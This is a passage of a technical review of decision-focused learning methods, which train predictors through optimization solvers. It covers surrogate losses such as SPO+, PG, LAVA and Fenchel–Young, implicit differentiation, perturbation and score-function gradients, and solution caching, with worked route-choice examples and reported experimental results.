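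The constants are also poor. The bound for polyhedra contains the factor (1 + 2√3·D/W)^(1−d), where d is the number of unknown costs, D is the diameter of S and W is its smallest width. D is at least as large as W, so with 40 unknown costs this factor is below 10⁻²⁵. The theorem describes how the loss shrinks as data accumulate, but it does not help decide how much data to collect.

El Balghiti and colleagues studied a different gap, between the decision loss on the training data and the decision loss on new data. Suppose that a linear model predicts d costs from p features and that S is a polyhedron with K corners. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

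expected decision loss ≤ average training loss + 2ω√(2dp·log(nK²)/n) + ω√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where ω is the largest decision loss possible. The number of corners often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so it is important that K appears only inside a logarithm. The data requirement then depends mostly on dp, the number of coefficients in the model.

For example, a grid of 5 by 5 junctions with one-way streets has 40 streets and 70 routes from corner to corner. With five features, the model has 200 coefficients. The bound exceeds ω, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about 30,000 examples. With a million, it guarantees a gap of at most about 0.19ω. Worst-case bounds of this kind are usually much larger than the actual gap. However, the result holds for every linear predictor at once, whether or not the model is well-specified and however it was trained. It does not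 provide a way to find a predictor with a low training loss.

If S is strongly convex, El Balghiti and colleagues can avoid the direct dependence on d and p. The distance to degeneracy of ĉ is then its length, and they replace the training loss with a stricter version that adds a penalty when ĉ is shorter than a chosen margin. With a suitable limit on the size of the coefficients, the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of dp. The bound is useful only if most forecasts are longer than the margin.

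### A surrogate for models that cannot fit

A misspecified model makes large errors somewhere, whatever its parameters are. This is a problem for SPO+ because the loss keeps growing with the size of an error on the wrong side. A forecast of 20 for route B adds only one minute to the driver's trip, but its SPO+ loss is 21. Training can therefore make decisions worse elsewhere in order to shrink a few very large SPO+ losses.

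Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, proposed perturbation-gradient (PG) losses, which stay close to the decision loss even for large errors. They start from V(ĉ), the lowest forecast cost. If we add a small multiple λ of the true cost vector to the forecast, too small to change the decision, V rises by λ times c·w∗(ĉ). The true cost of the chosen decision is therefore the slope of V in the direction c, a fact known as Danskin's theorem. V itself is continuous, so a difference between two nearby values can approximate this slope:

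PG loss = [V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − hc)] / h,

where h is a small positive number. Take h = 0.1 in the route example, and subtract the best possible cost of 9. The loss is then 0 for forecasts of B up to 9.9, rises in a straight line to 1 at a forecast of 10, and stays at 1 from there on. The jump has become a steep ramp, and a forecast of 20 is no worse than 10.5.

The gradient is [w∗(ĉ) − w∗(ĉ − hc)] / h, which takes two solver calls per example. A smaller h brings the loss closer to the decision loss but makes the ramp steeper and harder to descend. Gupta and Huang prove that if h shrinks as the dataset grows and the forecasts have a smooth enough distribution, the decision loss of the predictor with the lowest average PG loss approaches the lowest its model class allows. When the feasible set is a polyhedron, the gap between the two shrinks like n^(−1/2). They describe this as the first such guarantee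 for a differentiable surrogate that does not require a well-specified model or symmetric noise.

The drawback is that PG losses are not convex, and minimizing them is NP-hard in the worst case. The guarantee applies to the true minimizer, which gradient descent may miss. In their experiments, Gupta and Huang started from the SPO+ solution and chose h using separate validation data. They also point out that convexity helps little with neural networks, where even SPO+ is not convex in the weights.

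Gupta and Huang's simplest test involves a single yes-or-no decision. As a feature x rises from 0 to 2, the expected cost of acting falls steeply, drops below zero at 0.5 and levels off at −0.2. The predictor is a straight line. Even with unlimited data, the least-squares line crosses zero at about 1.14 and misses about 42 percent of the available gain, although another line crosses at 0.5 and misses none of it. With asymmetric noise, only training with the PG losses gave an excess loss that shrank to zero as the dataset grew. As they made the model less suitable, SPO+ deteriorated nearly as fast as least squares. On a standard shortest-path problem, however, PG and SPO+ performed about equally well.

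### Losses that need no solver during training

Each solver call for SPO+ or a PG loss can be slow if the problem is large. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, avoid these calls by using the fact that a corner of a polyhedron is optimal if and only if none of its neighbouring corners is cheaper. Their LAVA loss compares the true best decision with each neighbour v under the forecast:

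LAVA loss = the sum over neighbours v of max(ĉ·w∗(c) − ĉ·v, −ε).

The margin ε, set to 0.1, stops the loss from rewarding a lead larger than necessary. In the route example, B's only neighbour is A. Forecasts of 10.5 and 9.7 for B give losses of 0.5 and −0.1, and −0.1 is the lowest possible value. The loss is convex, and evaluating it takes only a few multiplications once the neighbours are known.

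Finding the neighbours before training is usually quick. It can become intractable at corners where more constraints meet than are needed to define the corner, because many different sets of constraints then define the same point. Berden and colleagues found that LAVA greatly reduced training time with little loss of decision quality, particularly on problems with few such corners.

LAVA needs only a record of the best decisions, not the costs behind them. It therefore works when nobody recorded the costs, but it treats a one-minute mistake the same as a one-hour mistake. If route B has a cost of 11 on 60 percent of days and 4 on the rest, minimizing the LAVA loss selects route A, which is better on most days, even though B has the lower average cost.

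Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, use the costs but no past decisions. Because the decision loss ignores the length of ĉ but grows with the length of c, they scale every true cost vector to length one and weight each example by the original length:

WISE loss = ‖c‖ · ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖².

This is weighted least squares with a rescaled target. The forecast that minimizes its expected value is E[c | x] / E[‖c‖ | x], which points in the same direction as the mean and so leads to the same decision. WISE is therefore Fisher consistent without a symmetry assumption, and it selects B in the 60-percent example. Wan and Liu prove that, for a well-specified model, the excess decision loss shrinks like n^(−1/2) in general and like 1/n on rounded sets, both faster than the known rates for SPO+.

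Here, however, "well-specified" means that the model class contains the rescaled mean. Dividing by the expected length can turn a linear relationship into a curved one, so a linear model that fits the costs perfectly may be misspecified for WISE. The loss also does not use the feasible set S. Adding 100 minutes to both routes changes the target and weight of every example, even though it does not change any decision.

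Wan and Liu tested WISE with linear predictors on simulated data. On shortest-path problems, it trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods they compared it with. It made better decisions than those methods when the true costs were close to linear in the features, and about equally good ones when the costs were strongly nonlinear. On a knapsack problem with 16 items and two capacity limits, its advantage was clearest with training sets of only 100 to 400 examples.

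## How can a gradient pass through a continuous optimization problem?

Training can keep the decision loss, which SPO+ replaces, and compute its gradient through the solver. By the chain rule, that gradient is a product of three factors: how the true cost changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the forecast, and how the forecast changes with the predictor's parameters. The first and third are routine to compute, but the second is harder because a solver usually has no formula to differentiate. If the decision changes smoothly with the forecast, however, we can find the derivative by differentiating the equations that define an optimum.

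### Differentiating the optimality conditions

A quadratic program chooses a decision z to minimize ½zᵀQz + q·z, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h. If the problem is convex, z is optimal exactly when it satisfies the constraints and there are multipliers ν and λ ≥ 0 with

Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0, and

λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A multiplier is the rate at which the optimal objective value changes as its constraint is loosened. The first equation means that the constraint terms, weighted by their multipliers, cancel any first-order gain from moving z. The second means that an inequality with slack has a multiplier of zero.

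Now let the forecast change q by a small amount dq. The solution and the multipliers must move so that the equations still hold, which requires

Q dz + Aᵀdν + Gᵀdλ = −dq,

A dz = 0, and

λᵢ(G dz)ᵢ + (Gz − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0 for every i.

The unknowns dz, dν and dλ enter linearly, so solving one linear system gives the change in the decision. This is implicit differentiation, which finds the derivative of the solution from equations the solution satisfies.

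For an example, let a firm send a share w_A of its drivers along route A and a share w_B along route B, and add ½‖w‖² to the forecast cost, which favours an even split. If the forecasts are 10 for A and 10.5 for B, the best shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Both are positive, so the inequality multipliers are zero and stay zero. If only B's forecast changes, the system is

dw_A + dν = 0, dw_B + dν = −dĉ_B, and dw_A + dw_B = 0.

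Its solution is dw_B = −½dĉ_B. B actually takes 9 minutes, so the average trip takes 10 − w_B minutes, and raising B's forecast lengthens the average trip at a rate of half a minute per minute of forecast. A gradient step therefore lowers B's forecast, which is the right correction.

With a forecast of 4, every driver takes B. The constraint w_A ≥ 0 now binds with a multiplier of 5, and the last condition reduces to 5dw_A = 0. Neither share changes, so the gradient is zero.

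### Solvers as layers of a network

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) builds this calculation into a neural network layer whose output is the solution of a quadratic program. The solver factorizes a version of the KKT matrix to find the solution. The gradient calculation reuses that factorization, so it adds almost nothing to the running time.

Finding the solution takes the most time. That time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, so a problem twice the size takes about eight times as long, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at around 1,000 variables. They also wrote a solver that handles many problems at once on a graphics processor. It solved 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor.

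OptNet users had to put their problem into the standard quadratic form by hand. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) automated this step for a much wider class of convex problems. The user writes the problem in CVXPY, a modelling language for optimization, and the software converts it into a cone program, a standard form that can express any convex problem. The method restricts how parameters may appear so that the conversion is a linear map plus a constant. Its derivative is then a fixed matrix, which the software combines with the derivative of the cone solver.

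The resulting package, cvxpylayers, was about as fast as the OptNet solver on dense quadratic programs and roughly five times faster on a sparse one, where most matrix entries are zero. It assumes that the problem has a single solution. At points where the derivative does not exist, the linear system may have no solution, and the software then returns a least-squares approximation. Training can continue with this approximation, but it is only a heuristic.

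### Stock, power and batteries

Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, used implicit differentiation for problems where a single forecast may not be enough. Their predictor outputs a probability distribution p(y | x; θ) for the unknown quantity y. The solver then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under that distribution:

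z∗(x; θ) = the z that minimizes E[f(x, y, z)], with y drawn from p(y | x; θ).

Training adjusts θ to reduce f(x, y, z∗(x; θ)) for the observed values of y. If the decision violates a constraint, the gradient step reduces the violation instead. For objectives that are not quadratic, Donti and colleagues solve a series of quadratic approximations and differentiate the last one.

Their first experiment used a version of the newsvendor problem with simulated demand and extra costs that grow with the square of the order and of the error. They compared their method with fitting the demand distribution by maximum likelihood (two-stage training) and with a model that outputs the order directly. When the true demand model and the predictor were both linear, maximum likelihood did best. When the true model was nonlinear but the predictor was linear, maximum likelihood did very poorly and task training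 did much better. Task training also beat the direct approach, which had to learn from data the cost structure already built into the solver.

The second experiment used more than eight years of data from a real electrical grid. The operator schedules generation for each of the next 24 hours and incurs a penalty of 50 per unit of shortage but only 0.5 per unit of excess, plus a squared penalty for any mismatch. Output can change only by a limited amount from hour to hour. A neural network forecasts mean demand, and the solver assumes that actual demand follows a bell curve around that mean.

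The network trained on squared error had the lowest forecast error, but the task-trained network had a 38.6 percent lower decision cost. The squared-error network was a strong baseline because its solver already accounted for the high penalty for shortages. But Donti and colleagues knew that real demand does not follow a bell curve with a constant spread, and task training could shift the forecasts to compensate.

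A simpler method achieved most of this gain. Donti and colleagues also trained a network on squared error with more weight on examples where decisions were costly, and the task-trained network's cost was only 8.6 percent lower. Relative to a cost of 100 for the ordinary squared-error network, the reweighted network's cost was about 67 and the task-trained network's was about 61. However, the results of reweighting varied widely, and the method requires costs that can be separated into individual decisions.

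In the third experiment, a battery operator buys and sells electricity over 24 hours using price forecasts. The objective combines trading profit with a penalty for deviating from half charge and a smaller penalty for rapid charging or discharging. The table gives the decision cost over ten runs as mean ± spread, where a negative cost is a net gain.

| Half-charge penalty | Rapid-charging penalty | Squared-error training | Task training |
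|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.45 ± 4.67 | −2.92 ± 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.96 ± 4.85 | 2.28 ± 2.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 131 ± 145 | 95.9 ± 29.8 |
| 35 | 15 | 173 ± 7.38 | 170 ± 2.16 |

Task training had the better average in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The clearer effect is that its results varied less from run to run. Prices had many outliers and spikes, and Donti and colleagues suggest that the task-trained model learned to hedge against them.

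### Smoothing a linear program

A linear program has no quadratic term, so Q is zero. At a corner, the binding constraints alone determine the decision, so the solution to the linear system is dz = 0. At a tie between corners, the system has no unique solution. Implicit differentiation therefore gives a zero gradient where the decision loss is flat and no well-defined gradient where it jumps.

*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) adds a penalty γ‖w‖² to the objective during training, which turns the linear program into a quadratic one. The paper proves that the quadratic program's solution is differentiable for almost every forecast, and that under the forecast costs this solution is worse than the best decision by at most γ times the squared diameter of the feasible set. After training, the method sets γ to zero and solves the original problem.

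The firm's penalty of ½‖w‖² corresponds to γ = ½. The smoothed loss below is the average delay when drivers split between the routes, and the actual loss is the delay when the solver picks a single route.

| Forecast for B | Share on B | Smoothed loss | Gradient for B's forecast | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
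| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training now evaluates decisions that nobody will carry out. A forecast of 9.7 already selects the right route, but the smoothed loss keeps pushing it down until it reaches 9. The smoothed decision also depends on the overall scale of the forecasts. Doubling (10, 10.5) to (20, 21) leaves the driver's choice unchanged but cuts B's share from 0.25 to zero.

The last row shows a more serious problem. With a forecast of 20, the driver takes the wrong road, yet the gradient is still zero because smoothing only has an effect when the two forecasts are within 2γ of each other. The gradient at 20 would be nonzero only if γ exceeded 5, but then even a perfect forecast would send fewer than 55 percent of drivers along the better road.

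The method can still work well in practice. Wilder and colleagues tested it on a matching problem built from a citation network. The predictor uses the words in two papers to estimate whether one cites the other, and the solver pairs 50 papers with 50 others to include as many true citations as possible. With a two-layer network trained for accuracy, the pairings included 3.49 citations on average. Training the same network through the smoothed solver raised this to 6.15, even though its predictions were far worse by cross-entropy, the standard measure of accuracy. Its cross-entropy was 0.69, against 0.22 for the network trained for accuracy, and a predictor that gave every pair a 50 percent chance would also score about 0.69. With a one-layer network, however, decision-focused training yielded only 2.50 citations, hardly more than the 2.45 from random choice.

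### Using a surrogate with a differentiable solver

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* measured how often smoothing leaves the gradient at zero. The test problem was to pick the most valuable of up to 100 items whose predicted values were whole numbers. With a smoothing strength below 1, the gradient of the decision loss was zero. Above 1, the gradient was nonzero, but the smoothed solution began to differ from the true one. At a strength of 5, the two differed by 1.165 on a scale where choosing a different item counts as 2.

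The proposed remedy is to minimize a surrogate even when the solver is differentiable. One candidate is SPO+, and another is a contrastive loss,

(ĉ − c)·(w∗(c) − w(ĉ)),

where w(ĉ) is the smoothed decision. Its gradient contains the term w∗(c) − w(ĉ), which is not zero when the decision is wrong, even if a small change in the forecast would not move the decision. For the forecast of 20, this term is (−1, 1), so a gradient step raises the forecast for A and lowers the one for B.

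On shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems, both surrogate losses, SPO+ and the contrastive loss, led to better decisions than minimizing the decision loss through the same differentiable solver. But SPO+ did about equally well with an ordinary solver, so its advantage did not depend on differentiating through the solver. The contrastive loss did need the differentiable solver, because without it training stops as soon as the right decision scores even slightly better than the alternatives. The practical gain was speed, since training with the contrastive loss and DYS-Net, a fast approximate solver, often took a third of the time and gave decisions close to the best available.

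The KKT multipliers can also save time. In *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025) consider problems where the solver picks one option from each of several groups, subject to shared limits. For example, each worker gets one job, and each job can take only one worker. The multiplier on a job's limit acts as a penalty for choosing that job. Subtracting these penalties from the predicted values lets the solver choose each worker's job separately, and a smooth formula, the softmax, can approximate that choice.

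Training then needs the full solver only occasionally, to update the prices. On assignment and knapsack problems, the method matched or beat existing decision-focused methods with far fewer solver calls. Its main guarantee assumes that the problem has whole-number solutions even when they aren't required, which is true for assignment but generally not for knapsacks. It also requires the limits to be known.

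### When the forecast enters the constraints

Suppose a van can carry 10 kilograms, and two parcels weigh 6 and 5. If the forecast weights are 5 and 4, the solver selects both parcels, which overloads the van. If the parcels weigh 5 and 4 but the forecasts are 6 and 5, the solver selects only one, although both would fit. The forecast errors are equal in size, but only the first produces a plan that can't be carried out.

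Implicit differentiation can supply gradients for the constraint parameters A, b, G and h as well as for the costs. Amos and Kolter used these gradients to learn the rules of 4-by-4 Sudoku from 9,000 solved puzzles. Predicting constraints makes the loss hard to define, because a plan based on them may be impossible to carry out, and the true cost of an impossible plan has no obvious meaning. The 2023 survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues left out predicted constraints for this reason. Hu and colleagues, for example, address the problem by including the cost of a corrective action, such as sending a second van. This works if a correction exists and someone can price it.

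Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, avoid corrections by combining two losses. Write each constraint as gᵢ(w; ρ) ≤ 0, where ρ contains the unknown parameters, ρ̂ is their forecast, and m is a small margin. If the plan ŵ computed from ρ̂ breaks any true constraints, the first loss is

infeasibility penalty = the sum over the broken constraints of max(0, m − gᵢ(ŵ; ρ̂)).

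It pushes the forecast to rule that plan out. For the overloaded van, it raises the predicted weights until their total exceeds 10. On its own, this loss could make the predicted weights so high that the van always leaves empty. The second loss therefore pushes the forecast to allow the truly best plan w∗:

optimality-preserving loss = the sum over all constraints of max(0, m + gᵢ(w∗; ρ̂)).

If both losses are zero, ŵ is optimal. It satisfies the true constraints, so its objective value cannot be lower than that of w∗. And w∗ satisfies the predicted constraints, so the solver would have returned it if its objective value were lower than that of ŵ. In training, Mandi, Berden and colleagues use smooth versions of the two losses and minimize α times the first plus 1 − α times the second. A higher α puts more weight on avoiding impossible plans.

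They tested the method on a knapsack problem with unknown weights, a knapsack problem with unknown capacities, and the problem of buying ores with unknown metal content to make brass. Training on squared error produced infeasible plans in 33, 60 and 53 percent of cases. With α = 0.8, the rates fell to 6, 4 and 18 percent, but the feasible plans were further from optimal. The decision loss is calculated only on feasible plans, so it covers a different set of cases for each method.

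## How can a predictor learn through a solver with discrete choices?

Implicit differentiation needs equations that hold at the optimum and change smoothly with the forecast. Problems with discrete choices, such as which parcels to load or in what order to visit customers, generally have no such equations. The solver may also be a commercial program whose inner workings the user cannot see. A training procedure can still change the costs it passes to the solver and compare the solutions. Several families of methods learn this way, differing in how they change the costs and what information they require about the true outcome.

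### Adding the true cost to the forecast

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, introduced a method known as black-box interpolation, which calls the solver twice per example. The first call gives the decision w∗(ĉ). The method then computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that decision, adds a multiple of it to the forecast, and calls the solver again:

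gradient for ĉ = [w∗(ĉ + λg) − w∗(ĉ)] / λ.

For the decision loss, g is the true cost vector c. With a forecast of 10 for route A and 10.5 for route B, the second call uses the costs 10 + 10λ and 10.5 + 9λ. If λ is below 0.5, route A still looks faster, so both calls return A and the gradient is zero. If λ is above 0.5, the second call returns B and the gradient is (−1, 1)/λ. A step against this gradient raises the forecast for A and lowers the forecast for B, which is the right correction. If the forecast for B were 20, λ would have to exceed 10 for the second call to return B.

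Vlastelica and colleagues prove that the formula is the gradient of a continuous function that replaces the jumps in the loss with slopes. In the route example, this function is 0 for forecasts of B up to 10, rises in a straight line to 1 at 10 + λ, and stays there. The PG loss of Gupta and Huang subtracts a multiple of the true cost instead of adding one, so its slope lies on the other side of the jump. A larger λ gives a useful gradient over a wider range but moves the function further from the real loss. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that λg is about as large as the forecasts themselves, and they found that its exact value mattered little.

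The loss can compare solutions directly, without involving costs. One experiment trained a network on 10,000 maps from the computer game Warcraft II, each labelled only with the lowest-cost path across it. The network assigned a cost to every square, a standard shortest-path algorithm found the path, and the loss counted the squares on which this path and the true one differed. On new maps, 96 percent of the predicted paths were optimal for 12-by-12 grids and 94 percent for 30-by-30 grids. For an ordinary image network that output the path directly, the figures were 23 percent and 0 percent. In another experiment, a network trained only on pictures of national flags and the shortest tours through the countries' capitals learned roughly where the capitals lie on the globe.

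A faster variant by Sahoo and colleagues, which Mandi and colleagues describe in their survey, skips the second solver call and uses −g as the gradient. It also scales the forecast to length one to keep training stable. For the decision loss, g equals c whatever the solver returns, so this procedure turns the forecast toward c, and the feasible set has no effect on training.

### Averaging over noise

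Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the forecast and average the solver's answers:

w_ε(ĉ) = E[w∗(ĉ + εZ)],

where Z is the noise and ε its strength. A small change in the forecast changes how often each decision comes up, so the average moves smoothly even though each individual answer jumps.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between the two route forecasts. If the forecast for B is 10.5, the solver picks B 31 percent of the time, and the average loss is 0.69. Raising B's forecast increases this loss at a rate of about 0.35, so a gradient step lowers the forecast.

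Training can estimate this rate without looking inside the solver. For Gaussian noise,

derivative of w_ε(ĉ) = E[w∗(ĉ + εZ) Zᵀ] / ε,

so the samples that estimate the average decision also estimate its derivative. The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss, though not for the original one. Each sample costs a solver call, but Berthet and colleagues note that a single sample per example can be enough, because gradient descent on small batches of data is noisy anyway.

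Estimates vary widely from sample to sample if the noise is too weak, and noise that is too strong obscures the forecast. The amount of smoothing depends on the scale of the forecasts, as it does with the quadratic penalty.

Berthet and colleagues show that averaging over noise is equivalent to adding a smooth penalty to the optimization problem, much as Wilder and colleagues add a quadratic term. Unlike with the quadratic penalty, the gradient is never exactly zero, but it may still be too small to help in practice. With a forecast of 20 for route B, for example, the gradient is below 10⁻²².

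Their remedy is a different loss, the perturbed Fenchel–Young loss, which is convex in the forecast and has a simple gradient:

gradient for ĉ = w∗(c) − w_ε(ĉ).

This is the truly best decision minus the average noisy one. For the forecast of 10.5 it is (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69), and for 20 it is almost (−1, 1), so a badly wrong forecast gets a strong correction. The formula requires a record of the best decision, but not the true costs or the derivative of w_ε. On the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, Berthet and colleagues used one noise sample per example, and the network predicted the paths accurately after a few passes through the data.

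But like the LAVA loss, the Fenchel–Young loss ignores the size of mistakes. If B costs 11 on 60 percent of days and 4 on the rest, the average loss is lowest when the noisy solver picks B 40 percent of the time, which happens at a forecast of about 10.25. With that forecast and no noise, the driver takes A every day, even though B has the lower mean cost.

Niepert and colleagues combined noise with black-box interpolation in a method called implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE), which adds the same noise to the forecast in both solver calls. With a forecast of 10.5 and λ = 0.3, interpolation alone gives no signal. With noise of standard deviation 1, the two answers differ in about 11 percent of samples, and those samples all move the forecast in the right direction.

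### Learning from the outcome alone

The methods so far use the solver's answer to work out how the loss depends on the forecast. Silvestri, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning*, use only the loss itself. In training, the predictor outputs the mean μ of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The method draws a forecast ĉ from this curve, passes it to the solver, and observes the resulting loss L(ĉ). The gradient of the average loss is

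gradient for μ = E[L(ĉ)·(ĉ − μ)] / σ².

This works because changing μ changes only the probability of drawing each forecast, not the loss that forecast leads to, so there is no need to differentiate the loss. In reinforcement learning, the same estimator is called REINFORCE. After training, the solver receives μ without noise.

Suppose μ is 10.5 for route B and σ is 1. If the sampled forecast is 11, the driver takes A and the loss is 1, so the gradient estimate is 0.5 and the next step lowers μ. A sample of 10.2 also leads to A, but the estimate is −0.3, which raises μ, the wrong direction. A sample of 9.5 leads to B, so the loss and the estimate are both zero. The estimates average 0.35, as before, but their standard deviation is 0.63.

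The driver can also use the actual travel time, 9 or 10 minutes, instead of the decision loss. This leaves the average estimate unchanged but raises its standard deviation to about 9.5. If the driver first subtracts the average travel time of 9.69 minutes, the standard deviation falls to 0.40. Silvestri and colleagues do something similar by rescaling the losses within each batch of examples. They also let training adjust σ, which generally shrank over time and brought the smoothed loss closer to the real one.

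The score-function method only requires the loss to be bounded, so the unknown quantities can appear in constraints or in a nonlinear objective. It was tested on a knapsack problem with 50 items of unknown weight, where the planner could add or remove items afterwards at a penalty. At the highest penalty, its average relative loss was 0.21, compared with 0.62 for two-stage training. When only the items' values were unknown, more specialised methods did better. The relative loss was 0.003 for SPO+ and 0.002 for the Fenchel–Young loss, compared with 0.009 for the score-function method and 0.022 for two-stage training. The score-function method needed about 150 passes through the data, while the others took 40 to 45.

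### Comparing solutions from a stored pool

*Contrastive Losses and Solution Caching for Predict-and-Optimize* (Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping a pool of the feasible solutions that the solver produces during training, which most methods discard. The pool starts with the best decision for every training example. For each new forecast, the method calls the solver with a small probability and adds the answer to the pool. The rest of the time, it looks up the pooled solution v̂ with the lowest forecast cost, which is much faster. According to Mandi and colleagues, calling the solver 5 percent of the time is often enough.

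Mulamba and colleagues then minimize the contrastive loss from the previous section, with v̂ in place of the smoothed decision. Subtracting c keeps the predictor from reaching a loss of zero by forecasting zero for everything:

(ĉ − c)·(w∗(c) − v̂).

For the forecast of 10.5, this is 1.5, and its gradient is w∗(c) − v̂ = (−1, 1). As long as v̂ stays the same, the true costs only add a constant, so they affect the gradient only through the best decision.

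In tests on knapsack problems with three capacities, training with this loss led to average decision losses of 764, 562 and 327, compared with 989, 1,090 and 433 for two-stage training. A version that compares the best decision with every solution in the pool was less reliable, with losses of 1,024, 770 and 2,474.

The lookup can also replace the solver in SPO+ and black-box interpolation. But the pool may lack the solution that a bad forecast would lead to. If B was the faster route on every day in the training data, the pool starts with only B. Every forecast then has a contrastive loss of zero until a solver call happens to return A.

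In 2022, Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues recast the problem as one of ranking the pooled solutions. Mandi and colleagues set out three losses of this type:

- The pairwise loss is positive unless the best decision beats each other solution by a margin under the forecast. The LAVA loss is similar, with neighbouring corners as a fixed pool.
- The pairwise-difference loss squares the error in the forecast gap between the best decision and each other solution. At 10.5, the forecast has B half a minute behind A, when it is really one minute ahead, so the loss is 1.5² = 2.25.
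- The listwise loss turns the costs of all pooled solutions into probabilities and compares the forecast probabilities with the true ones. With two routes, the formula is the one Bradley and Terry used for preferences. The true costs give B a probability of 73 percent, and the forecast gives it 38 percent.

The pairwise-difference and listwise losses need the true costs, which lets them take account of how much worse one solution is than another.

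### Making the solver's work cheaper

Shah and colleagues make all the solver calls before training. For each example, their method, locally optimized decision losses (LODL), samples forecasts around the true costs, calls the solver on each, and fits a convex function to the resulting decision losses. The predictor then trains with these fitted functions as its loss. With 50 samples for each of 1,000 examples, this takes 50,000 solver calls regardless of the number of training passes, and the calls can all run in parallel.

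The fitted functions can lead to poor forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Silvestri and colleagues give an example in which a quantity is equally likely to lie between 1 and 2 or between 5 and 6. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 5.5. But if we fit a quadratic around the minimum of each case's loss and average the two, the lowest point is at 3.5, midway between the cases. A 2024 successor to this approach by Shah and colleagues needs fewer samples, and its fitted losses stay close to the decision loss further from the training examples.

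Another option is to solve an easier problem during training, which for whole-number problems can mean allowing fractional decisions. An earlier study of SPO+ by Mandi and colleagues found that this made training much faster with no significant loss of decision quality. However, Silvestri and colleagues construct a case where some forecasts are perfect for the easier problem but lead to a much worse decision in the original one.

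*Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole-number requirement but splits up the constraints. For a van with a weight limit and a volume limit, the method makes two copies of the loading plan, one that obeys only the weight limit and one that obeys only the volume limit. It gives each parcel a number, called a multiplier, that penalizes disagreement between the two plans. It computes the best multipliers from the true parcel values before training, then keeps them fixed. The volume problem does not involve the forecast, so training only has to solve the weight problem, with the multipliers added to the forecast values.

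The solution to this simpler problem may break the volume limit, so a low training loss does not guarantee good decisions on the full problem. In experiments, though, the method did better than standard decision-focused training on large instances, including knapsack problems with up to 300 items and 10 limits, and portfolios of up to 400 assets. The method works with both SPO+ and I-MLE.

A neural network that imitates the solver would be faster still, and differentiable. Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization*, tested this on continuous problems and found that it fails badly if the network is trained in advance. Such a network is accurate only for costs like those in its training data. As the predictor changes, its forecasts drift outside that range, and the network returns poor decisions and misleading gradients. On a portfolio problem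 with a fairly simple relationship between features and prices, the decision loss was 154 percent. Training the predictor for accuracy first reduced this to 15 percent, but ordinary two-stage training achieved 2.9 percent and differentiating the real solver achieved 0.9 percent.

Kotary and colleagues avoid the drift by training one network to map features directly to a decision. Its loss on the same problem was between 1.5 and 2.2 percent, and it made decisions at least ten times faster than a solver. However, the network doesn't produce a forecast that people can inspect or use in another problem.

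All these methods assume a fixed training set. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2026) consider data that arrive over time, while the objective and the data distribution may change. They smooth the objective so that it has a gradient, and use random perturbations and a near-optimal solver to handle its nonconvexity. Their two algorithms have the first guarantees for this setting. One guarantee limits the total loss relative to the best fixed predictor in hindsight, and the other limits it relative to a predictor that may change over time.

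### What each method needs to observe

The table compares the main methods. Solver calls are per example and training step.

| Method | Solver calls | Main source of bias | What to tune | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box interpolation | 2 | Ramps replace jumps | Step size λ | True costs, or the best decision if the loss compares decisions |
| Perturbed optimizer with the decision loss | 1 or more | Noise smooths the loss | Noise strength, number of samples | True costs |
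| Perturbed Fenchel–Young loss | 1 or more | Ignores the size of mistakes | Noise strength, number of samples | Best decision |
| Score-function estimator | Usually 1 | Noise smooths the loss | Noise strength, variance reduction | Realized cost of the sampled decision |
| Contrastive and pairwise losses | About 0.05 on average | Solutions missing from the pool; ignores the size of mistakes | Solver-call probability, margin | Best decision |
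| Pairwise-difference and listwise losses | About 0.05 on average | Solutions missing from the pool | Solver-call probability, temperature (listwise) | True costs |
| Learned losses | None, after many before training | Shape of the fitted function | Number and spread of samples | True costs |

A navigation company with sensors on every road can record the true costs and use any of these methods. If it has only the routes expert drivers chose, and assumes they are the best, it can use the methods that need only the best decision. A driver who knows only how long each of their own trips took can use only the score-function estimator.

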